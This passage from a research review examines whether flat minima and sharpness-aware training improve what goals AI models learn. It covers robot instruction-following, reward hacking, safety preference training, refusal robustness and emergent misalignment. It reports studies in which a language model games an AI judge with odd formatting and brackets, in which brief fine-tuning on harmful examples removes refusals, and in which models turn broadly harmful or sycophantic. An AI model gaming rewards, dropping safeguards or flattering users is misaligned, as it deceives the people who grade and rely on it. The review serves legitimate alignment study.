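Zhang and Bisk also measured sharpness in separate parts of the default model and found that the action head was about six times as sharp as the vision or language part. Applying SAM to the action head alone made it flatter, but success on LIBERO-PRO stayed at around 37%, below the 42.2% from applying SAM everywhere. In the same analysis, the whole default model had a sharpness of 0.016. If that figure is comparable with those in the table, lowering the learning rate made the model sharper and much better at following instructions.

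So SAM probably helped, but the sharpness score does not explain why. Part of the benefit could come from how SAM spreads learning across features, as in the experiments by Springer and colleagues, though nobody has tested that explanation on these robots.

#### Goal and skill in the physical trial

The simulated results give some reason to think that the gain was not only in skill. On the 40 training tasks, the default model succeeded 96.9% of the time. The model with the lower learning rate scored 1.4 percentage points lower and the SAM model 1.1 points lower, so all three were about equally good at the tasks they had practised. Still, the success rate for new instructions does not distinguish a robot that competently repeats its old task from one that reaches for the right object and drops it, since both fail.

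The physical trial used a separate measure for this. Zhang and Bisk set up five table-top scenes with household objects such as a salt shaker, sunscreen and hand cream. For each scene, they recorded 50 demonstrations of putting one object in a basket. Every object appeared somewhere in the demonstrations, so the robot had seen how to grasp each one. In testing, they asked for a different object from the one demonstrated in each scene, and changed the background in three of the five.

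Average success was 13.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 36.3% with SAM. The grounding rate, the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the requested object, comes close to measuring the goal separately from the skill.

Zhang and Bisk report that grounding improved less than success on some tasks. In some cases, the ordinary model already reached for the right object but failed to grasp it accurately. Some of the rise in average success from 13.8% to 36.3% was therefore a gain in skill. They give no average for grounding, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from choosing the right object.

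#### What SAM preserved

Zhang and Bisk think SAM preserved knowledge the model already had. Before fine-tuning, the vision-language model could distinguish butter from cream cheese. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations damaged that ability or weakened its influence on the robot's actions.

As a check, they plotted how four versions of the vision-language model represented objects in ordinary photographs. Objects of the same kind formed clear clusters before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning disrupted the clusters, while fine-tuning with SAM largely preserved them. The result supports their account, but it is a visual comparison and doesn't show that the clusters caused the robot to follow instructions.

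On this account, flatness preserved an existing ability that narrow training would otherwise have overridden. It did not create a goal or choose between two equally new ones. Flatness could therefore help in post-training if the pretrained model already tends to do what people intend and the fine-tuning data are too narrow to maintain that tendency. The result gives much less reason to expect flatness to help when the pretrained model lacks the intended goal, or when post-training is supposed to remove a bad one.

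### Flat reward and robust skill

The robots learned by imitation. For reinforcement learning, *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) shows that an agent whose reward stays high when its weights change a little also tolerates small errors in its actions.

The idea is that changing the weights changes the actions. Suppose an agent has one weight w, its action is 2w, and its reward stays at the maximum as long as w moves by no more than 0.1. Moving w by 0.1 moves the action by 0.2, so the reward also stays at the maximum when something else, such as a gust of wind, pushes the action by up to 0.2. With many weights, their result is:

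Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + a small correction

E is how far the weights can move without loss of reward, J describes how the actions change with the weights, and Δ is the size of the action error the agent can tolerate. As written, this is an upper limit on the tolerated error, so it does not guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

In one demonstration, an agent had to reach a target beyond two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, took the short route and passed dangerously close to the obstacles. An agent trained with PPO and SAM kept a safer distance. Lee and Yoon also report that SAM made simulated walking and running robots more robust to disturbances in the actions, the physics or the reward.

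Both navigation agents headed for the same target, and SAM changed how safely they got there. In CoinRun, SAM could likewise make an agent better at running to the right under disturbances.

### When the exploit is sharp

Later work suggests that flatness can affect what a language model pursues, at least when the reward itself is faulty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build on Lee and Yoon's result. Reward hacking means getting a high score from a flawed scoring system without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Their method changes what training maximizes:

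average score − γ × ‖gradient of the average score‖²

The second term penalizes weights at which the score changes quickly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument that this should reduce reward hacking has three steps:

1. The penalty steers training toward flat regions of weight space.
2. In a flat region, the model is less likely to produce pairs of similar answers that get very different scores.
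3. If the true quality of an answer changes only gradually, a large difference in score between similar answers must be partly a scoring error. Avoiding such pairs avoids that kind of error.

They prove a version of this for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements. The result doesn't strictly apply to text, where it is harder to say how similar two answers are.

They tested the method on small language models learning to solve school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a second language model judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems. The "KL penalty", the usual remedy, discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.

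| Scoring and model size | Before (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, but true accuracy soon stopped improving. The gradient of the score began to grow at about the same time, as the theory predicts.

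The gradient penalty added 3 to 4 points when a rule checked the answers, compared with 20 and 66 points when a judge did. A general improvement in skill should have helped about as much in both cases, so most of the gain under the judge probably came from avoiding the exploit. This is better evidence about aims than a rise in accuracy alone, because a model could get a high score from the judge without solving the problem.

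This evidence concerns a particular kind of stand-in, though. Fooling the judge depended on odd formatting, and a small change in the answer could change the score a lot. Running right in CoinRun is not fragile in this way, because it earns full reward on every training level. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour wrong solutions that happen to be flat, and could then cause reward hacking, though they did not see this in their experiments.

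In the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, a commenter doubts that reward hacking is generally more brittle than honest work. The commenter argues that hacking is not a natural category from the model's perspective, so there is no reason to expect all hacks to be sensitive to changes in the weights. The results with the judge show that some exploits are sharp, but they don't show how common such exploits are.

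Two other studies extend the approach. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports less reward hacking in image generators after flattening the reward with respect to both the images and the weights. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) trains language models with SAM on problems with checkable answers, and is mainly about reasoning ability.

### Changing the training levels instead

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead address goal misgeneralization by changing the levels an agent trains on. Like SAM, their method prepares for a worst case, but it looks for the worst level rather than the worst nearby weights. SAM evaluates those weights on the same data, so an agent that has only seen coins at the right-hand end will never see one anywhere else.

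It measures how poorly the agent does on a level by regret, the highest possible reward on that level minus the agent's reward. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to reduce it. If the agent ignores the coin, levels with a moved coin produce high regret, so the adversary picks them more often.

This fixes a weakness of ordinary training, where an agent that pursues the stand-in loses little average reward if conflicts are rare. When reward runs from 0 to 1, that agent's regret on a level with a conflict can be as high as 1. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has zero regret on every level, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the ideal agent's loses at most 0.01 on any level, including one with a moved coin.

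Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the stand-in goal is to collect more keys than it needs.

With ordinary training, the mouse needed conflicts in about 10% of levels to learn the true goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. With fewer conflicts, it still did well on levels without a conflict, but competently pursued the stand-in on levels with one. In the corner maze, every version of the regret method worked when 1% of levels had a conflict. The strongest version, which also edited levels and was given the best possible reward on each, worked in all three mazes even when only one level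 in 100,000 had a conflict.

The weaker versions were less reliable. A developer usually has to estimate the best possible reward from what the agent has already achieved. In the key maze, this estimate was often too low on the levels that mattered, and ordinary training did better than the level-editing method. When no training level contained a conflict, the method worked only if its edits could create one.

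The method also needs a reward that is correct on the unusual levels it finds. Such a reward is easy to provide when the goal is to reach cheese in a maze, but much harder to provide when a language model has to choose between being honest and pleasing the person who grades it.

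## Safety training of language models tested on new kinds of request

To train language models for safety, developers usually collect comparisons rather than write a reward function. Each request in the data comes with two answers and a label for the safer one, and the model learns to favour the safer answers. The developers hope it will also behave safely on kinds of request that aren't in the data.

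Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, uses this loss:

loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β × [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model's probability of producing a given answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. β is a scale factor, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m grows as the model shifts probability from rejected to preferred answers. If β = 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, m rises from 0 to 0.46 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49.

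### Flattening the safety-related weights

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, combined preference training with a form of SAM. Their method, ShaPO, looks for the worst nearby point by changing only the weights that seem to matter for safety. They argue that flattening every weight would constrain the model in ways that have nothing to do with safety, and could make it generalize worse. The method works as follows:

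1. Train a probe to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the activity in the model's last layer. The probe defines a direction in that activity.
2. Compare this direction with the vector that each neuron adds to the model's internal activity, and select the 1% of neurons whose vectors match it best.
3. At every fifth training step, make a SAM update in which the uphill move changes only the selected weights, while the update itself changes the whole model. The other steps are ordinary.

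To support the selection, they measured how much each neuron contributes to the rise in loss when the weights change in the most damaging way. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise, and the same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. It is less clear what the probe detects. When they translated the probe's direction into words for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the closest matches were mostly obscenities, along with "hypocrisy" and "immoral". For the larger LLaMA-3-8B, many of the closest matches were fragments of code.

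Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and tested on four others. Do-Not-Answer has requests that a model should decline, HarmBench has prompts built to draw out harmful answers, HH-RLHF-Safety comes from preference data that Anthropic collected, and SaladBench has indirect or multi-step requests with hidden harmful intent. The table gives the percentage of LLaMA-3-8B's answers that one automated judge, MD-Judge, rated unsafe. Dr.DPO is an earlier variant of DPO designed for a worst case in the preference data rather than in the weights.

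| Training | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF-Safety | SaladBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.58 | 87.50 | 65.10 | 73.14 |
| DPO | 14.18 | 41.00 | 23.05 | 31.55 |
| Dr.DPO | 0.96 | 2.00 | 4.58 | 3.52 |
| ShaPO | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2.94 | 2.48 |
| ShaPO with a reward model | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.86 | 1.13 |

ShaPO greatly improves on DPO, but Dr.DPO is the fairer baseline. ShaPO can build on any preference loss, and these runs can't have used plain DPO, because selective flattening on top of plain DPO left about 26% of answers unsafe. The figures for the reward-model version on the training dataset match those that Yang and colleagues give elsewhere for a run built on Dr.DPO. Dr.DPO had already removed most of the unsafe answers. The HarmBench rates move in steps of half a point, which implies 200 prompts, so ShaPO gave one unsafe answer there, compared with four for Dr.DPO.

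### How much flatness contributed

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained every version of LLaMA-3-8B with plain DPO and changed only which weights they flattened. They report the percentage of answers rated unsafe by MD-Judge and by a second judge from NVIDIA.

| Weights flattened | Familiar requests, MD-Judge | Familiar requests, NVIDIA | New benchmarks, MD-Judge | New benchmarks, NVIDIA |
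| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.57 | 14.41 | 28.78 | 16.91 |
| Random selection | 26.89 | 14.34 | 28.56 | 16.87 |
| All | 25.56 | 13.03 | 26.83 | 15.12 |
| Safety-related | 27.32 | 13.91 | 26.31 | 14.12 |

(The averages for the new benchmarks differ a little from the plain means of the four rates, probably because larger benchmarks count for more.)

Selective flattening lowered the unsafe rate on new benchmarks by 2.5 points according to MD-Judge and 2.8 according to the NVIDIA model. Flattening every weight also lowered it, but by about half a point less on the first measure and one point less on the second. This is some evidence that flattening helps, but the case for being selective rests on those two differences, which have no error bars.

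According to MD-Judge, selective flattening did slightly worse than no flattening on familiar requests but better on new ones. A method that simply strengthened the safety training should have improved both. The pattern is consistent with flattening changing how well the training generalizes. But there was little room for improvement in generalization, since plain DPO's unsafe rate was only 2.2 points higher on the new benchmarks than on the familiar requests, and the two sets of requests may not be equally difficult.

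Changes to the training signal had much larger effects. Yang and colleagues also trained with scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates how harmful an answer is. MD-Judge's average unsafe rates on the new benchmarks were:

| Preference loss | Alone (%) | With reward model (%) | With reward model and selective flattening (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 28.78 | 17.33 | 15.98 |
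| Dr.DPO | 3.72 | 2.25 | 1.30 |

With plain DPO, the reward model lowered the rate by 11.5 points, and flattening lowered it by another 1.4. Replacing DPO with Dr.DPO lowered it by 25 points without any deliberate flattening. Flattening looks better in proportional terms when the rate is already low. It cut a remaining rate of 2.25% by about two-fifths, though that is less than one answer in a hundred.

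In experiments with two smaller models, they also flipped up to 40% of the preference labels used in training. The version with the reward model held up best, but this is weak evidence for flatness because the reward model had been trained separately on PKU-SafeRLHF and could supply information that the flipped labels had destroyed. The version without a reward model provides stronger evidence, since it also beat the older methods at every noise level.

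### Why the curvature figures do not show cause

Yang and colleagues also compared the maximum curvature of four models with each model's win rate. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose its answer over the safer answer in the dataset.

| Model | Maximum curvature | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 25.2 | 42.82 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 69.19 |
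| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 82.50 |
| ShaPO | 6.2 | 85.45 |

Flatter models won more often, but the models compared differ in much more than flatness. Most of the improvement comes from adding safety training and then from switching to Dr.DPO, neither of which is designed to find a flat region.

Low curvature could be a result of successful training. The curvature of −ln σ(m) with respect to the margin m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at m = 0, 0.105 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. A model that separates safe answers from unsafe ones by a wide margin therefore tends to be in a flat region of this loss, even if nobody tried to flatten it. ShaPO produced the widest margins during training. If the measured curvature belongs to a loss of this kind, a wide margin could explain both the flatness and the wins.

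Separating these explanations would require models with equal margins but different curvature. The experiment that varies which weights are flattened comes closest, since it holds the loss and the data fixed. Safety improved by two to three points, but Yang and colleagues don't report curvature for those models.

### What a refusal says about values

Refusals are closer to values than image labels are. A model that declines a harmful request is often able to fulfil it, so a change in refusals reflects how the model uses its abilities. But many different aims lead to the same refusals on most harmful requests. A model might refuse because it aims to protect the people who would be hurt, because the request resembles training requests whose answers were labelled as bad, or because the request contains crude words.

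New kinds of harmful request are mostly a diversity shift, because the right response is still to refuse. As in CoinRun, distinguishing the aim of refusing harmful requests from the aim of refusing alarming words requires cases where the two conflict. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program uses alarming words for a harmless purpose, while a request for help deceiving an elderly relative can be harmful but politely worded. SaladBench covers part of the second kind, because it disguises harmful intent. ShaPO's improvement over Dr.DPO on SaladBench, from 3.52% to 2.48%, is therefore the most informative of the four results about which aim a model has learned.

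The benchmark scores count only unsafe answers and don't cover harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues argue that ShaPO's higher win rate rules out excessive caution, but they also use the win rate to measure safety, and they calculated it on requests from the training dataset. These results don't show whether ShaPO made the model more concerned about harm or just quicker to refuse.

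### What flattening does for skill

Other work on flatness in post-training is about how well a model learns what its training rewards. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) use SAM to address a known fault of DPO, which often lowers the probability of the preferred answer during training.

For example, suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the label prefers the second to the third. Consider only the part of the update that pushes the third answer down. With a step size of 1, it changes the scores that determine the probabilities by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, because the score of each other answer rises in proportion to that answer's current probability. The new probabilities are about 83%, 14% and 2%. The first answer has gained all the probability the third lost,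 as well as some from the preferred answer.

In their simplified model, Luo and colleagues follow the gap between the model's probabilities and the label. Along a direction with curvature λ, one step multiplies this gap by about:

1 − ημ(λ + rλ²)

Here η is the learning rate, which is negative when training pushes an answer down, μ depends on the size of the input features, and r is a rescaled version of SAM's radius. With ημ = −0.5 and no SAM, the gap grows by 20% per step in the steep direction, where λ is 0.4, and by 2% in the shallow one, where λ is 0.04. With r = −1, the growth falls to 12% in the steep direction and hardly changes in the shallow one. A positive r would speed up the growth when training pushes an answer down.

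Their practical version perturbs only the model's output layer, so it adds almost no computation. They report that it consistently improved DPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion weights. This makes training on preferences more reliable, which is useful when the preferences are right, but it gives no reason to expect the model to learn a better goal when the labels reward a proxy for what people want, such as flattery.

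*Flat-RLVR* describes itself as the first use of SAM in language model post-training, although ShaPO and the logit-space method both appeared months earlier. It addresses a side effect of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers: as a model becomes more likely to produce the correct solutions it already favours, rarer correct solutions can disappear. With ordinary training, the model lost 6.3% of the mathematics problems that the original model could solve in 256 attempts and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. With SAM, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%.

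Across two small models and three training algorithms, SAM raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points and left single-attempt accuracy about the same. The 95% intervals overlapped in all six comparisons. The paper checked that SAM found a flatter region by making small random changes to the weights, which raised the loss by 0.06 with SAM and 0.44 without it. Like the robot results, these figures suggest that flattening preserves abilities a model had before narrow training.

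Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied preservation more directly, by flattening the model before post-training begins. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the rise in pretraining loss is roughly:

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the move. For a given distance, halving the curvature halves the forgetting. The formula assumes that the pretrained model is near a minimum and that the move is small. In their tests on models with 60 million weights, the formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, so it worked as a rough upper limit.

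Researchers pretrained small models with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), then fine-tuned them on five datasets. After the 60-million-weight models were fine-tuned on computer code to the same level, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 with ordinary pretraining but only 0.1 with SAM. The SAM models had lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning. Pretraining with a higher learning rate, or shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls, also reduced forgetting.

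In a larger test, they applied SAM only to a late stage of training for OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. Before post-training, the SAM model's average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary model. Its score then fell less during post-training. The drop was 31% smaller on one mathematics dataset, 22% smaller on another and 35% smaller on a dataset of general instructions. For a fourth dataset, about music, the paper is inconsistent, reporting an improvement in its results and no improvement in its conclusion.

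Watts and colleagues compared models that had learned the new task equally well, so flatness did not simply make the models resist training. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning and measured what the model still knew, so they don't show what would happen in preference training or reinforcement learning. A flatter pretrained model might keep good tendencies through post-training, but it might equally keep bad ones, just as the image classifiers kept following the box.

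### Whether refusals survive later training

Safety training is often followed by more training, for example when a customer adapts a model to a new task. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked how far a model's weights can move before it loses its safety or its skills. They changed the weights of several language models in random directions and retested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals of harmful requests.

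Benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance from the original weights and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin, which they define by these scores rather than by the training loss. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the basin for refusals was as wide as the basin for general ability, while the basin for coding was narrower. In Mistral, the basin for refusals was much narrower. Random changes to the weights can therefore destroy refusals before general ability in Mistral, but not in the Llama and Qwen models tested.

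Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, however. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that a very short move along it destroyed every ability. Real fine-tuning fell between this worst case and random movement. Moving Qwen2.5-7B toward an official update of the same model had much the same effect as moving it at random, while fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples taught the model to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Its refusals collapsed, but its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

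That last result shows that a model can lose its refusals while keeping its skill, and that a basin wide in most directions offers little protection against training that targets refusals. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

They prove a guarantee for any direction, including the worst. Suppose a model still gets an average safety score of p after random noise of size σ changes each weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a total distance d, the average score with the noise is at least:

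Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported values are p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score is then 0.61 if d is 0.003 and 0.24 if d is 0.006.

These distances are tiny for a model of this size. With about 7 billion weights, changing each one by 0.00001 moves the model a distance of about 0.84, and a single step of Adam can easily do that. After such a step, the guarantee would be practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose. A basin ten times as wide would cover moves ten times as long, but still not ordinary fine-tuning.

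The researchers added random noise to the weights throughout pretraining to widen the basin. This reduced forgetting in later fine-tuning and worked better than SAM in their comparison. The experiment used a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights, so it provides little evidence on whether the same method would protect refusals in a large safety-trained model.

### What predicts how far trained values carry over

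Several studies measure how a learned value or trait spreads to new situations. They don't try to change the shape of the loss, and their main comparisons include neither sharpness nor SAM, but they give some indication of what else affects this spread.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios in which a model has to choose between two actions, each supported by a different value. The researchers took the values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values in all, and measured the effect on 66 values.

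Suppose a model acts on honesty in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ afterwards. The carry-over score is:

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5. Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45. The best possible result for a measure of this kind was about 0.89, so much of the carry-over remained unexplained.

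They also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values. After training, they inserted a message in the model's own voice that went against those values, and checked whether the model returned to them. Models whose six values had similar internal representations returned more often, with a correlation of 0.43. The choice of values to train together may therefore affect how firmly a model holds them. These correlations are not comparable with ShaPO's percentage points, but they suggest that a developer could learn something useful about carry-over without measuring flatness.

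*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a test similar to CoinRun to preferences. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between AI assistants. In every example, the same values are paired with the same superficial features. The user might, for instance, always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally. The test then swaps the features, and the model must predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is just.

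Nine models chose by the value 30% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the value raised this rate somewhat, but it stayed below 50%.

The examples support both explanations equally, so the result shows a leaning toward the superficial one rather than a mistake in reasoning. The model is also predicting something about someone else from examples in its prompt, and its weights do not change, so the result is not evidence about trained values or flatness. Fine-tuning models on the same choices with and without SAM, then swapping the features, would test both directly.

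Unwanted traits seem to spread in a fairly regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one field, such as medicine, then counted how often they did so in others. (The spread of harmful behaviour from one field to many is called emergent misalignment.) For each pair of fields, the results fell close to one line:

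Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

β is the slope, which measures how strongly the trait carries over. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line. The trait spread less because the model had learned it less. For one model, different amounts of weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13, and so did LoRA compared with training all the weights.

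Restricting training to a few layers made a larger difference for unsafe advice. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, a starting rate of 10% for unsafe do-it-yourself advice would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. That 8-point difference is about three times the effect of selective flattening in ShaPO's controlled comparison, though the traits and tests differ. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the trait was about as common in new fields as in the training field.

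The line also suggests that a fairer test of flattening would compare models that show a harmful trait equally often in the training field. If SAM lowers the trait in new fields only because the model learned less of it, SAM has not changed how the trait generalizes. Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary the use of SAM or averaging, and they studied bad traits, so good values might not follow the same lines.

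In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to teach a model something narrow without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep it well behaved on other subjects. In another, they taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training problems, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at arithmetic but also began to agree with wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine.

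Of the seven remedies they compared, a penalty for drifting from the original model worked best:

loss = loss on the new task + γ × KL(original model, new model)

The KL term measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ on the examples of good behaviour, and γ sets its strength. Simply adding those examples to the training data taught the model to behave well on them but not in general. Giving them enough weight to prevent the bad behaviour made the model worse at the new task. The KL penalty reduced this trade-off but did not remove it.

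Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. Flattening has the advantage of needing no such examples, but it tends to protect whatever the model already does, whereas the penalty lets a developer choose which behaviour to protect.

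## When the more stable solution is a broadly harmful one

If flattening protects whatever a model already does, it matters which behaviours are stable in the first place. One experiment compared a model that gave harmful advice only about medicine with one that was harmful on many subjects. The broadly harmful model was more stable.

### Emergent misalignment

The comparison grew out of research on emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from one field to many. Betley, Tan and colleagues made the effect known in 2025 with *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to put security holes into code without telling the user, and the model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. What the model learned from the examples therefore seems to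 depend on the intent they imply.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites rates from the original work of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

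That rule partly separates aims from skill, but models with nearly the same overall rate can still differ greatly in which behaviours have increased. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. "Broadly misaligned" therefore describes how far harmful behaviour spreads, not a single goal.

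### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow lesson

A model trained to give bad medical advice can become misaligned in general, instead of changing only its medical advice. One explanation is that general misalignment is much easier to reach than the narrow kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, credit this finding to Soligo and colleagues, who trained models of both kinds and compared them.

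Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model broadly misaligned. Training it to give bad advice only about medicine was harder. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not work, because the model still became broadly misaligned when one example in six was bad, and it hardly learned to give bad medical advice when there was enough good advice to prevent this. Penalizing changes in the model's answers outside medicine, with a drift penalty like the one Azarbal and colleagues used, did work.

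| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice from other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a drift penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong, because with a weaker one a model could give no misaligned answers to general questions, yet become broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied its fine-tuned weights by a larger factor. Such a model had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly to affect its answers before the weights were scaled up. The comparison used only models that did not become broadly misaligned under this scaling.

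The researchers trained narrow and general versions using three methods, each of which changed a single layer of a 48-layer model. The simplest method added one fixed vector to the layer's activity. The other two used LoRA, the low-rank correction described earlier, at rank 1 (the smallest possible) and rank 32. The researchers then compared the versions on two measures.

The first they called efficiency. If θ₀ is the original model and Δ is the change that fine-tuning made, they computed the loss on the medical training data at

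θ₀ + sΔ

for a range of scale factors s. This gives the loss at different sizes of change in the same direction. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.

The second measure was stability under noise. They replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount. If y is as long as x, the new vector has the same length as the old one but points in a different direction. With ε = 0.6, it contains 0.8 of the original and 0.6 of the noise. The loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one in all three set-ups.

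Finally, they removed the penalty and continued training narrow models on the bad medical advice. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. Restoring the penalty could eventually push a general model back to the narrow solution, but the penalty had to stay in place to keep it there.

### What the comparison says about flatness

In this experiment, stability was associated with how broadly a value applied, not with how good it was. A developer who chose between the two models by resistance to noise would have picked the one that was harmful on every subject. This is the clearest counterexample so far to the hope that models at flat minima tend to have better aims.

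It is still not a clean test of flatness, because the general solution also had the lower loss. For that reason alone, it would be favoured in ordinary training and under the free-energy formula, whatever the width of the two regions. To isolate flatness, one would need to test whether SAM or averaging favoured a narrow or a general model when both had equal loss.

The noise measure scales the noise to the size of the fine-tuned change, which was larger for the narrow solution. If that change were twice as large and the loss surface equally curved around both solutions, the same ε would move the narrow model twice as far and raise its loss about four times as much. Some of the narrow model's apparent fragility could therefore come from the size of the change. The narrow model was also not at a minimum of the medical loss, since it moved away as soon as the penalty was removed.

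The noise test also used only medical data. It shows that the general model kept giving bad medical advice under noise, but not whether it stayed harmful on other subjects. A small change to the weights might barely affect the medical loss and still alter the answers to general questions. And since training changed only one layer, the result might not hold when training changes every weight.

The comparison also included no broadly good model, which would have had a high loss on data that reward bad advice. So the result shows that a stable solution can be harmful, but it gives no reason to think that harmful values are generally more stable than good ones.

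Nadaf measured curvature more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to test whether the original, aligned model sits in a valley with a flat floor leading toward misalignment. Such a valley would explain why the model drifts that way so easily. Nadaf derived eight directions in weight space from the fine-tuning updates of three misaligned models and measured how the loss rises along them. The loss rises with the square of the distance in an ordinary valley, but would rise with a higher power in an unusually flat one, as with the w⁴ loss that gave a lower learning coefficient λ.

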